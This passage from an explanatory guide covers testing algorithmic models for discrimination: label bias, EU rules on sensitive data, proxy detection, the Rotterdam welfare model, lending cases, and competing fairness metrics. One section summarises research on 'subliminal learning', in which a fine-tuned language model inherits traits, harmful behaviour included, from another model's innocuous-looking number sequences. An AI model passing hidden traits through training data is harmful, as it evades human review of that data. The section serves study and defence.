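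Other researchers have looked for ways to choose a label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, from 2025, presents a tool called AEquity that compares candidate labels. In a test on the cost example, it identified the least biased label using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, from 2024, uses the same case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected when the label is biased.

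A checklist question helps only if the person answering it knows the field. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. To see the problem with that label, the reviewer also has to know that equally sick people do not use equal amounts of care.

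### How outcomes differ by group

Finally, the reviewer calculates how common each label is in each group. A large gap may reflect a real difference between the groups, how people were selected for the file, or the judgment of those who wrote the labels. The earlier steps help to tell which. In Rotterdam, for instance, if the gap between two groups had been smaller among randomly selected cases, the tips and category checks would have been the likely cause. The journalists asked the city how often investigators had found violations in each group, but it refused to release the figures.

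Rotterdam did compare groups by the scores the model gave them. It never ran the bias script in its code, but its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, told the journalists that the city had run similar tests and found some groups over-represented among the highest scorers. After an external audit, the city removed some of the variables linked to ethnicity and kept using the model. It suspended the model in 2021 because, it told Lighthouse Reports, it could not eliminate the bias. Continuing to score people after the tests had found a problem was therefore a greater failure than any lack of testing.

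### When the records do not state the protected characteristic

To make these comparisons, the reviewer must know who belongs to which group. Administrative files usually contain sex and age but often lack ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) gives the example of an agency that looks for fraud in student grants using type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. To learn whether this puts students of one ethnic group at a disadvantage, the agency has to know the students' ethnicity. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode are a poor substitute because they describe all residents, not just the students who receive grants.

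The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids organisations to process data on four of the six characteristics in the EU's anti-discrimination directives: ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. Organisations can process such data with a person's explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that they often cannot obtain valid consent, for example because an applicant who depends on the welfare office is hardly free to refuse.

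The original AI Act of 2024 made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a. An organisation may now process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that it meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
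- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
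- It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these conditions make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties makes it difficult to bring in an outside auditor. Every retrained model needs a new test, so under the deletion rule an organisation may have to collect the data again when it retrains the model.

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from using public services. A city that buys a welfare model may now test it with ethnicity data, but the second paragraph "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

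Even when developers have permission to use data on ethnicity or religion, someone still has to ask people for it, and some will decline to answer. Existing records can also be unreliable. According to the cardiovascular article, race and ethnicity are sometimes missing or wrong in electronic health records.

### Estimating ethnicity from surname and address

US rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants for non-mortgage loans about their race, so regulators and lenders have long estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method combines census data on how people with the applicant's surname describe their race and on the racial makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood.

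Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a country's population, 40% of the people with a certain surname, and 50% of the residents of a certain neighbourhood. The surname alone gives odds of membership of 40 to 60, or 0.67. In the neighbourhood, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1, which is four times the national odds of 20 to 80. If surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, a person with this surname who lives there has odds of:

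0.67 × 4 ≈ 2.7

This corresponds to a probability of about 73%. The reviewer can either assign this person to their most likely group or count them as 0.73 of a member.

The errors can hide discrimination. Suppose a bank approves 50% of applicants from the minority and 70% of everyone else. The reviewer has only estimates, so 20% of the people classed as minority applicants are not members, and 10% of the people classed as non-members are. The approval rates in the two estimated groups are then:

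Classed as minority: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

Classed as others: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 70% = 68%

A true gap of 20 percentage points appears as a gap of 14, because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. A reviewer who knows the error rates can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.7.

The correction works only if the classification errors are unrelated to the lending decision, and often they are not. The method tends to misclassify minority applicants who live in mainly White areas. If these applicants are also richer and get loans more easily, the minority applicants it classifies correctly will tend to be poorer, and the measured gap may be too large. The problem is worse when the lender's model also uses the address, because part of the apparent difference between ethnic groups is then a difference between neighbourhoods. These estimates can reveal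 a large gap across thousands of applicants, but they are weak evidence that a small gap does not exist, and they cannot establish any one person's ethnicity.

### Could a reviewer have foreseen Rotterdam's bias?

A reviewer without data on group membership can still read the list of a model's inputs. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that reading this list would have been enough to identify the bias in Rotterdam's model before the city used it. They single out inputs such as the number of children, a mother's age at her first childbirth, the length of the current relationship and the Dutch-language requirement. Together, these describe a migrant woman who became a mother early and has a large family.

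Dutch welfare policy had a history of suspicion towards such women. In the 1970s, for example, publicly funded research linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. The chapter also notes that the list did not include how much money people received or whether they met the legal conditions for it.

Rotterdam's Court of Audit examined the variables in the city's model and named fluency in Dutch as one that could lead to unwanted discrimination. When journalists tested the model, people who had not met the language requirement were almost twice as likely as others to be in the high-risk group. Parents were slightly more than twice as likely to be in that group as people without children.

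But van Schie and colleagues wrote after the journalists had published these results, and they selected 14 of the 315 inputs. They also cite figures from the trained model for how much each input mattered. On a scale where age scores 100, the number of children scored 10.85 and the number of past unmarried relationships 0.45. Both inputs look intrusive, but no one reading the list could have known that the model would rely on one and hardly use the other. Nor could they have learned about the shortage of young people from the list.

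Rotterdam could have learned from the model's inputs which groups to worry about, but not how much worse the model would treat them. That would have been enough to justify testing the model on young mothers with poor Dutch before the launch in 2017. Reviewing inputs helps much less when they have no recognizable social meaning, as with the pixels of an X-ray.

Reviewing the training data can also help when an organisation tries to repair a model. In 2021, Rotterdam removed the input for whether a recipient was a woman and several language inputs, but it kept age at first childbirth. The city calculated this from the mother's age, so the model could still have used it to identify which recipients were women.

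### What a data review cannot find

Accurate data about an unequal world still leads to unequal predictions. Suppose a bank lent to everyone who applied and correctly recorded who defaulted. If employers pay members of a minority less, those borrowers will have smaller savings and default more often, and a model trained on the bank's records will give them worse scores. A reviewer will find the gap in default rates but no errors in the data to correct. Whether the bank may use the model then depends on whether it can justify the disadvantage and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

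A review also can't show which of the available patterns training will pick up, as the experiment with the BERT models demonstrated.

*Systemic Data Bias in Real-World AI Systems* (Falelakis, Dimara and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the limited auditability of training datasets among the gaps that remain under the EU AI Act. An employer that uses a large language model can review only the data it adds, such as past applications used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task).

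Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that even careful reading of such additions may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the work. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than before, although none of the sequences mentions animals.

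*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect can also transmit harmful behaviour, is particularly strong when teacher and student start from the same base model, and occurs in models that process images as well. One explanation that Nief and colleagues cite is that the trait is passed on through the digits on which the two models would have made different predictions. In the experiments behind that explanation, the effect disappeared when researchers excluded those digits from training.

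Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In the open models they studied, it depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. When they retrained the whole model, the effect vanished. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test included the same standard introductory instruction as the training, and in 12.9% without it. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%. These results do not explain the original findings on OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

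This differs greatly from Rotterdam's welfare risk model. The city trained its decision trees on records of people, not on another model's output, and the trees had no earlier version from which to inherit a preference. The closest practical case is a company that has a language model write or rate thousands of invented job applications, then fine-tunes a copy of the same model on them to screen real applicants. If the first model favours one group, the copy might acquire that preference even from text that a reviewer finds unobjectionable. The company should therefore record which model produced the data and test the finished system even if the review finds no problems.

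## Finding proxies among the inputs and deciding what to do with them

After reviewing the data, the developer has to decide which features the model may receive. The oldest rule is to leave out the protected characteristic itself. US credit regulation, for example, generally forbids lenders from considering race, sex or other protected characteristics when they assess an applicant.

Gillis and Spiess point out in *Big Data and Discrimination* that this rule is easier to enforce on a model than on a person. When a mortgage broker meets a customer, nobody can rule out that the customer's race affected the price. With a model, the lender can show that race was not an input. But the remaining features usually contain much of the same information (redundant encoding), so leaving race out guarantees little about the results.

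### What happens to the gaps when race is left out

Gillis and Spiess tested the rule in a simulation based on real mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990. The records did not include who later defaulted, so they simulated defaults at an overall rate matched to published figures. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 clients with about 50 variables each, and used it to predict default for 2,000 new clients. They assumed the lender sets prices directly from these predictions, so a gap in predicted default means a gap in price.

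A model trained without race gave similar results to one trained with it, and much of the gap between White, Black and Hispanic applicants remained. When the ten variables most correlated with race were also removed, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Gillis and Spiess warn against treating these results as facts about real lending. They also assumed that race has no effect on default beyond the applicants' other characteristics. Reconstructing race would therefore have done little to improve the model's predictions, and the remaining gap probably came mainly from differences in characteristics such as income. The simulation is good evidence that a lender can delete race and its closest correlates and still charge one group more, but weaker evidence that the model was using proxies for race.

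Leaving out a characteristic can even widen a gap. Suppose a credit score ignores loans from small finance companies, which members of a minority use more often. Among applicants with a score of 600, 10% of the majority default but only 6% of the minority, whose good repayment record is partly missing from the score. If the minority makes up 20% of these applicants, a model without ethnicity predicts the same risk for all of them:

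0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 6% = 9.2%

The minority applicants then pay as if their risk were about one and a half times what it is. A model given their ethnicity could correct the error, but using ethnicity this way could itself count as direct discrimination.

### Expert lists and correlations

US lenders have screened features for decades, partly because regulators send examiners to inspect them. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about this screening. One vendor said most firms start by having people read through the features to look for protected characteristics and check whether the rest are "intuitively related to credit worthiness". Lenders then calculate which features correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. Many keep the colour-coded lists mentioned earlier. They ban red features, analyse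 yellow ones further, and accept green ones because these have a clear and defensible connection with credit.

Experts can identify the obvious proxies with little effort. But Gillis and Spiess argue that requiring features to relate logically to loan default depends on intuition, because nobody knows exactly what causes default. Such a rule also fits poorly with machine learning, which selects features for their predictive power whether or not anyone can explain that power.

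Correlations can mislead too, because they average over everyone in the data. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, by Weerts and colleagues, gives an example from the Adult dataset, a sample of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to try out methods. One column records each person's position in the household. The researchers measured how closely it was linked to sex using mutual information, a score that runs from 0 (knowing one says nothing about the other) to 1 (each determines the other). The result was 0.271, which sounds moderate. The counts give a different impression:

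| Position in household | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

The column predicts sex almost perfectly for the 45% of people listed as husband or wife, but the score is moderate because the other categories include both men and women.

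Another method is to put the protected characteristic back into the model temporarily and see how a feature's weight changes. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this as a way to meet a New York rule that requires insurers to show that their features are not proxies that may lead to unfair discrimination. In the earlier car insurance example, adding sex to the formula would cut the weight of the magazine subscription from 3 percentage points to zero. A smaller fall would mean that sex accounts for only part of the feature's predictive value. The method suits formulas with one weight per feature, but a model like Rotterdam's, with 500 trees, has no single weight to compare.

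### The input accountability test

A feature can be related to sex for a good reason. If a job requires strength, a fair strength test will admit more men than women. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a test that distinguishes such features from those that penalise qualified people. They base it on Dothard v. Rawlinson, a 1977 case about minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards. The US Supreme Court accepted that a prison may need strong guards but rejected height and weight as a way to find them.

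The test has three steps:

1. Identify the quality the organisation legitimately needs, here strength, and measure it for people in the training data.
2. Calculate how much of the feature this quality explains. For height, the formula is height = α × strength + ε. The data determine α, and ε is the part of a person's height that strength does not explain.
3. Check whether ε correlates with the protected characteristic. If it does, leave the feature out.

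Bartlett and colleagues tried this on a simulated prison with 800 guards, 256 of them women. A cutoff of 5 feet 10 inches excluded 93% of female applicants and 61% of male applicants. The simulated women were also weaker on average, so those figures alone do not show that the cutoff is unfair. But after the researchers accounted for strength, female guards still met the cutoff 35 percentage points less often than male guards, so height failed the test. A muscle-mass measurement passed, with a remaining difference of about 1 percentage point that could easily be chance.

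The test depends on a fair measurement of the quality in step 1. If the prison has only managers' ratings and the managers underrate women, a feature with the same bias can pass. Using medical spending as a measure of illness has the same problem. A second measurement can reveal the bias. When Bartlett and colleagues simulated biased ratings and checked them against muscle mass, the ratings failed.

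In a very large dataset, the test can also reject harmless features. With 2 million simulated guards, muscle mass showed a statistically significant difference of 0.13 percentage points, although the researchers had built no bias into it. An organisation should therefore decide in advance how large a difference matters. It has to check the cutoff separately, because if the job requires a strength score of 60 and the prison sets the cutoff at 80, even a perfect strength exam will exclude women who could do the work.

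Bartlett and colleagues would exclude every feature that fails. This is a strict rule for a model with many features, because the features' errors can cancel out. One feature may underestimate women's strength and another overestimate it. Both would fail, even if a model that combined them treated women fairly.

### A test for values that reveal membership

The input accountability test needs a measurement of the quality the model is supposed to predict. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a test that needs only the feature and a record of who belongs to which group. Its author, Nirek Sharma, works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Because the company has a commercial interest in them, the experiments can't be treated as a neutral comparison, though anyone can check the mathematics.

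The developer takes one group and one feature and divides the feature's values into regions. For a feature such as household position, each category is a region. For income, the regions might be ten bands with equal numbers of people. The developer then calculates the group's share of the people in each region and flags the feature if any share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data, and B is the strength of evidence required. If B is 19, the test flags a feature when members of the group are at least 19 times as likely as everyone else to have a value in some region. For a group that makes up half the population, the threshold is:

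T = (19 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 19 × 0.5) = 9.5 / 10 = 95%

For a group that makes up 3%, it is:

T = (19 × 0.03) / (0.97 + 19 × 0.03) = 0.57 / 1.54 ≈ 37%

The threshold must be lower for small groups because their members are rare. If a lender used 95% for every group, the test would flag a value as a proxy for the 3% group only if it were about 614 times as common in that group as among everyone else.

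In the Adult dataset, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. Sharma also simulated a feature that revealed group membership only within a narrow range of its values. The group made up 20% of the records, so the threshold was 83%. In the most revealing region, 86% of the people belonged to the group, but the feature's overall correlation with membership was 0.02, so a lender that checked only correlations would have missed this proxy.

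The developer has to choose B and the size of the regions. Very small regions can reach a high share by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a margin of error. The paper suggests choosing B by looking at features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores. This makes decisions consistent but also makes current practice the standard.

The test can miss a proxy if the lender has only estimates of ethnicity. In one of the paper's examples, a true share of 95% appears as 86%, so the developer has to lower the threshold. Lowering it does not help if the lender also used the tested feature to estimate ethnicity, so a lender that estimates ethnicity from addresses cannot reliably test postcodes this way.

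### Features that form a proxy only together

Weerts and colleagues distinguish a simple proxy, which is a single feature, from a complex proxy, which is a set of features that reveals membership in a protected group only in combination. They give the example of a boys' school that later began to admit girls, say in 1990. Many women have attended the school, and many women elsewhere finished school before 1990, so neither fact alone reveals much about a person's sex. But everyone who finished at that school before 1990 is a man, which a test of one feature at a time would miss.

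A developer can look for complex proxies by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from all the inputs together. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same type of model as the one under review, so that it can detect the same kinds of combinations. If the second model predicts well, the inputs contain a proxy, but the developer still does not know which inputs form it. Searching for the combination produces false alarms. With the nearly 50,000 pairs of inputs in Rotterdam's model, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 2,500 pairs for each group even if none were a proxy, so the developer would have to check any finding on new data.

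Sharma acknowledges that the threshold test covers only simple proxies, and notes that if creditworthiness differs between groups, complex proxies may be essential for predicting who will repay. In that case, a lender could not remove them all without making the model useless. The lender would have to examine how the model's decisions affect each group.

### Why a proxy among the inputs is not proof of use

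A feature with high proxy capacity may not affect the scores, for instance because a better feature supplies the same information. To check whether the model uses a given feature, the developer can change only that feature in a person's record and see whether the score changes.

Complex proxies are much harder to detect than simple ones. Weerts and colleagues note that a developer could probably discover that a hiring model marks down CVs containing the word "women's". Doing the same for writing style would be difficult, because someone would have to produce two versions of an application that differed only in how male or female they sounded. Changing one feature can also miss its indirect effects. A hiring model might give no weight to an applicant's degree subject but great weight to years of programming experience, which depend partly on the degree.

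The list of features a model uses is not a reliable guide to how it treats different groups. Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted a lasso, a method that keeps only some of the available variables, to each sample. The selected variables varied considerably from sample to sample, but in the three models whose predictions they plotted, the pattern across racial groups was similar. A reviewer judging by the variables would have reached different conclusions about models that treated the groups much the same.

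### Remove, keep, cap or adjust

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes removing a proxy as a popular approach and suggests that policymakers may expect it of developers. Removal is the right choice when the feature contributes nothing else. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan argues that an organisation should remove any proxy that does not improve the model's accuracy. Suppose an employer hires 100 people with a model that uses their degree subject, and it picks 60 men and 40 women. Without that feature, it picks 50 of each, and the expected profit is the same. The employer then has no business reason to keep the feature. After removing it, the developer has to retrain the model and test it again, since other features may act as proxies in its place.

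Some proxies are too useful to remove. Fagan gives average credit scores of 734 for White Americans and 677 for Black Americans, but lenders use credit scores because they predict repayment. A lender that keeps such a feature needs to justify the disadvantage it causes, and should record that justification before launch, along with the alternatives it tried. Accuracy alone is a weak justification. As Bartlett and colleagues point out, it would allow a lender to refuse a whole minority neighbourhood because its average credit risk was slightly higher.

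Fagan also proposes a cap on how much proxy power a model may have. One way to measure this is R-squared, the share of variation in an outcome that a model explains. If a lender's model explains 65% of the variation in repayment and adding race raises this to 70%, the measured proxy power is 5 percentage points. Courts or regulators could set a limit (for example, 5 points) below which the lender could stop looking for a better model.

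This measure can fail, as another of Fagan's examples shows. A bank predicts defaults perfectly from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, but only because these reveal who is divorced. Adding marital status cannot improve a perfect prediction, so the measured proxy power is zero and the bank's formula would pass any cap on it. Fagan does warn that R-squared needs careful analysis. Capping how accurately the features can predict the characteristic would avoid this error.

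The remaining choice is to change the feature so that it reveals less. The length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but also indicates age. A lender could record every history longer than, say, 15 years as 15, so that the longest histories no longer identify older applicants. Sharma automates this idea with a second model, the adjuster, which calculates a correction from a person's other features and adds it to the proxy. The adjuster learns to lower the group's highest share in any region while keeping the corrections small. It needs the protected characteristic only during training.

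Sharma first tested this on simulated data. Removing features that the test had flagged and that predicted the outcome well lowered the model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. Adjusting them instead preserved 68% to 90% of the accuracy that removal would have lost, and every flagged feature then passed the test.

The second experiment used 2018 census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000. At B = 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race", because people in this category made up a large share of those without a high-school diploma. The table shows results for one type of adjuster, a small neural network. Accuracy gain is the increase in AUC over a model without the feature.

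| Version of the education feature | Highest group share in any region | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Strong adjustment | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjusted versions kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy gain, but the original gain was small. At B = 19, the level used in the simulation, the threshold for this group would have been about 72%, and the test would not have flagged education.

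A more basic problem is that adjustment makes each feature less revealing on its own but removes no information from the inputs as a whole. The adjuster calculates each correction entirely from the other features, and the final model receives those features too, so a sufficiently flexible model could work out the correction, undo it and recover the original value. A lender that uses this method can say that no single input is a strong proxy, but it still has to test whether the model's decisions have become any fairer.

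Deleting names and dates of birth from a language model's input leaves subtler cues, such as dialect. Sharma suggests a program that checks each text for signs of group membership and rewrites texts that reveal too much, for example by turning dialect into standard English. Sharma does not test this and notes that researchers have not extensively evaluated whether such rewriting preserves meaning. If it does not, an applicant could be turned down for a job because of a sentence the program changed.

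### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

EU law allows so few exceptions for direct discrimination that an organisation usually can't defend a directly discriminatory proxy by showing that it improves the predictions. Weerts and colleagues argue that using a proxy is direct discrimination, even if nobody intended it, when the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic and had a significant influence on the person's worse result.

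Courts have accepted such a link between pregnancy and sex, and between marriage and sexual orientation where same-sex couples cannot marry. British courts accept it only if everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic. In one case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men lost out, so this was direct discrimination, even though men under 60 or over 64 were unaffected. The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief can be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, although people may also wear such signs for political reasons.

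Weerts and colleagues conclude from these cases that using a proxy is direct discrimination only if people meet the criterion because of the protected characteristic, however strong the correlation. "Wife" in the Adult dataset would almost certainly qualify, since a married man would have been listed as "husband". Country of birth probably would not, even though all 23 people in the dataset who were born in Laos belong to the same racial category, because the Court of Justice has ruled that a person's country of birth does not establish their ethnic origin. A feature can therefore far exceed Sharma's threshold without its use being direct discrimination. A requirement to have finished at the former boys' school before 1990 could be direct discrimination even though neither the school nor the year would exceed the threshold alone. No one knows how large a combination of features the courts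 would accept as a single proxy.

US law is narrower. According to Weerts and colleagues, disparate treatment requires either intent or explicit classification by the protected characteristic. Fagan argues for a broader reading, in which knowingly using a near-perfect substitute counts as disparate treatment, whatever the purpose. He imagines a university that considers applicants' high schools. For a fifth of applicants, high school predicts race almost perfectly. If grades and test scores would serve the university's aims just as well, Fagan sees little justification for considering high school.

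Fagan also cites a case that counts against this reading. In 1979, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts policy that favoured veterans, although 98% to 99% of those veterans were men. His rule is better understood as a proposal for how the law could develop than as a description of current law.

If US courts adopted a test that depended on whether a lender knew about a proxy, lenders would have a reason not to look for proxies. A lender that tests its features, finds a near-perfect substitute for race and keeps it has created evidence that it knew. Black and colleagues found that perceived legal tensions already affect how much fair lending programmes achieve. An organisation in the EU has less to gain from ignorance, because a court can find direct discrimination whether or not anyone knew about the proxy.

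## Testing the model's results group by group

A lender that has screened every feature still does not know whether its finished model refuses women more often than men. To find out, it can run the model on past cases and count the results for each group. It does not need to know which correlation is causing a gap to detect one. Comparing false positive rates revealed the gap in the chest X-ray models, and it would also have revealed a gap that came from a postcode or from many weak clues combined.

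To test a model's results by group, the tester must also know which group each person belongs to, have enough people in each group, know what really happened to each person, and decide which rate to compare.

### Carrying out the test

The work consists of five steps:

1. Choose the groups. The legal list of protected characteristics is the starting point, but the tester also has to ask whom an error would harm. When police search a database of faces for a suspect, a wrong match harms a stranger in the database, so the test has to cover the people in the database as well as the suspects.
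2. Choose a measure and write down the reason for choosing it.
3. Decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, before anyone has seen a result.
4. Run the model on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in its training. Models usually perform better on their training cases than on new ones. The held-out cases should also resemble the people the model will score in use.
5. Report each rate with its margin of error and the number of people behind it.

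The right measure depends on which error does the most harm. A welfare office that investigates people should usually compare false positive rates, because these show the risk to applicants who have done nothing wrong. A hospital that screens for a disease also needs the true positive rate, the share of ill patients the model flags. According to *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024), US lenders traditionally compare approval rates. For interest rates, they divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much rates vary from person to person. If women pay 6.5% on average and men 6.2%, and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, the result is 0.3.

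The AUC is a poor choice for this purpose, as the X-ray models showed. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that the AUC combines a model's performance at every possible threshold, including many that no organisation would use.

A tester can compare selection rates without knowing outcomes, but the other measures require them. A bank cannot calculate how many good borrowers its model turns away in each group unless it lends to some applicants it would normally refuse. Biased outcomes also make the test misleading, as with the hospital model that predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients.

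An organisation should set the acceptable gap in advance because a difference can be statistically insignificant and still be too large. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that size. Suppose an employer will accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points and tests a model on 200 men and 200 women. The model selects 30% of the men and 28% of the women, with a margin of error of about 9 points on the difference. The difference is not significant, but the true gap could be anywhere from 11 points against women to 7 points against men, so the employer has not shown that the gap is within its limit.

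With 5,000 men, 5,000 women and the same two rates, the range would shrink to between 0.2 and 3.8 points against women. This difference would be statistically significant but within the employer's limit.

The procedure also works for large language models. An employer can run 2,000 old applications through the model, using the exact instructions it plans to use, and compare how often the model recommends people from each group. The employer should run each application several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Applicants will differ in their qualifications, so a gap does not prove that the model reacted to sex or ethnicity. Matched-pair tests, which change only one cue, are a better way to check for that.

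### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit on the gap between groups comes from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. Under the guidelines, a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group rate. If a model selects 30% of men, it should select at least 24% of women. New York City's audit law for hiring software uses the same kind of ratio.

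Black and colleagues report that several courts have adopted the rule, but courts and commentators treat it as a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as disparate impact if it is statistically significant. Courts often also ask for statistical significance, although the Supreme Court has declined to say how strong the statistical evidence must be.

The ratio does not reflect how many people are involved. A small firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. A large employer that selects 30,000 of 100,000 men and 27,000 of 100,000 women has a ratio of 0.9 and passes, even though it would have selected 3,000 more women at the men's rate.

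The result can also depend on whether the tester counts acceptances or rejections. Suppose a model lets 98% of men and 90% of women through to the next round. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, well above the limit of 0.8, but the model rejects women five times as often as men. The rule is a useful quick check for large gaps, but a ratio above 0.8 is only weak evidence that a model does no harm.

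### Why the measures give different answers

Suppose a model checks benefit applications for errors. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and errors appear in 40% of group A's applications and 20% of group B's. In both groups, the model flags 75% of the applications with errors and wrongly flags 10% of those without.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 400 | 200 |
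| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 36% | 23% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | 6% | 8% |
| False discovery rate | 17% | 35% |

Three measures of the same decisions lead to different conclusions about fairness. The model is harder on group A when judged by selection rates, but its false positive rates are equal for both groups. Its false discovery rates suggest that it is unfair to group B, because an investigator who visits someone from that group is twice as likely to be wasting that person's time.

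Here too, the result of the four-fifths rule depends on which outcome counts as favourable. If a flag were an invitation to a job interview, the ratio would be 23/36, or 0.64, and the model would fail. But a flag here leads to an investigation, so the favourable outcome is not being flagged. The model leaves 64% of group A and 77% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.83, so it passes.

The false discovery rates differ because of the base rates. In any group with base rate p, the number of wrong flags for each correct one is:

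wrong flags / correct flags = (1 − p)/p × false positive rate / true positive rate

For group A, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is 0.6/0.4 × 0.10/0.75 = 0.2, or one wrong flag for every five correct ones. For group B, it is 0.8/0.2 × 0.10/0.75 ≈ 0.53, or about one for every two. If both groups have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, their ratios will differ if and only if their base rates (p) differ.

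This is the core of a result that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2016. Suppose two groups have different base rates, and the model catches some true cases in each group but also flags some people wrongly. The groups then cannot have equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal false discovery rates all at once. In the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered three conditions:

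- A given score means the same probability in both groups.
- People who have the trait receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the trait receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

These proofs rule out exact equality on all the measures together, but improving one measure does not always make another worse. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the faultless applicants in group B instead of 10%. The false discovery rate there would have been 120/270, or 44%. Lowering the false positive rate to 10% would match group A's and also lower the false discovery rate to 35%, so both gaps would narrow. A more accurate model could then halve the false positive rate to 5% in both groups. This would reduce the false discovery rate to 9% in group A and 21% in group B, shrinking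 the gap from 18 points to 12.

The proofs also do not show how large the remaining gaps must be. If the base rates were 21% and 20%, the same model would have false discovery rates of 33.4% and 34.8%, a gap few people would worry about.

The conflict matters in practice when an organisation insists on closing the last gap, the difference in false discovery rates. To give group B the same rate as group A, the office could raise the threshold for group B until the model flagged 120 applications correctly and 24 wrongly. Faultless applicants in group A would then be more than three times as likely to be investigated as those in group B (10% against 3%). The model would also miss 40% of the errors in group B, compared with 25% in group A. Using a separate threshold for each ethnic group might itself be direct discrimination.

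Because the answer depends on the measure, the tester should publish results for the other measures alongside the chosen one. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how far several measures disagree about the same model. Half of it reflects how much their values differ, and the other half how differently they rank the groups. The threshold matters too, and calculating the index at a range of thresholds would show whether a conclusion depends on the one used in the test, but not which measure is right.

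Some of the difference between 40% and 20%, and so some of the conflict, may also come from biased labels.

### How many people a test needs

Small tests miss real gaps. Suppose a model would select 30% of men and 24% of women in the long run, exactly the four-fifths limit. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

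(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 855

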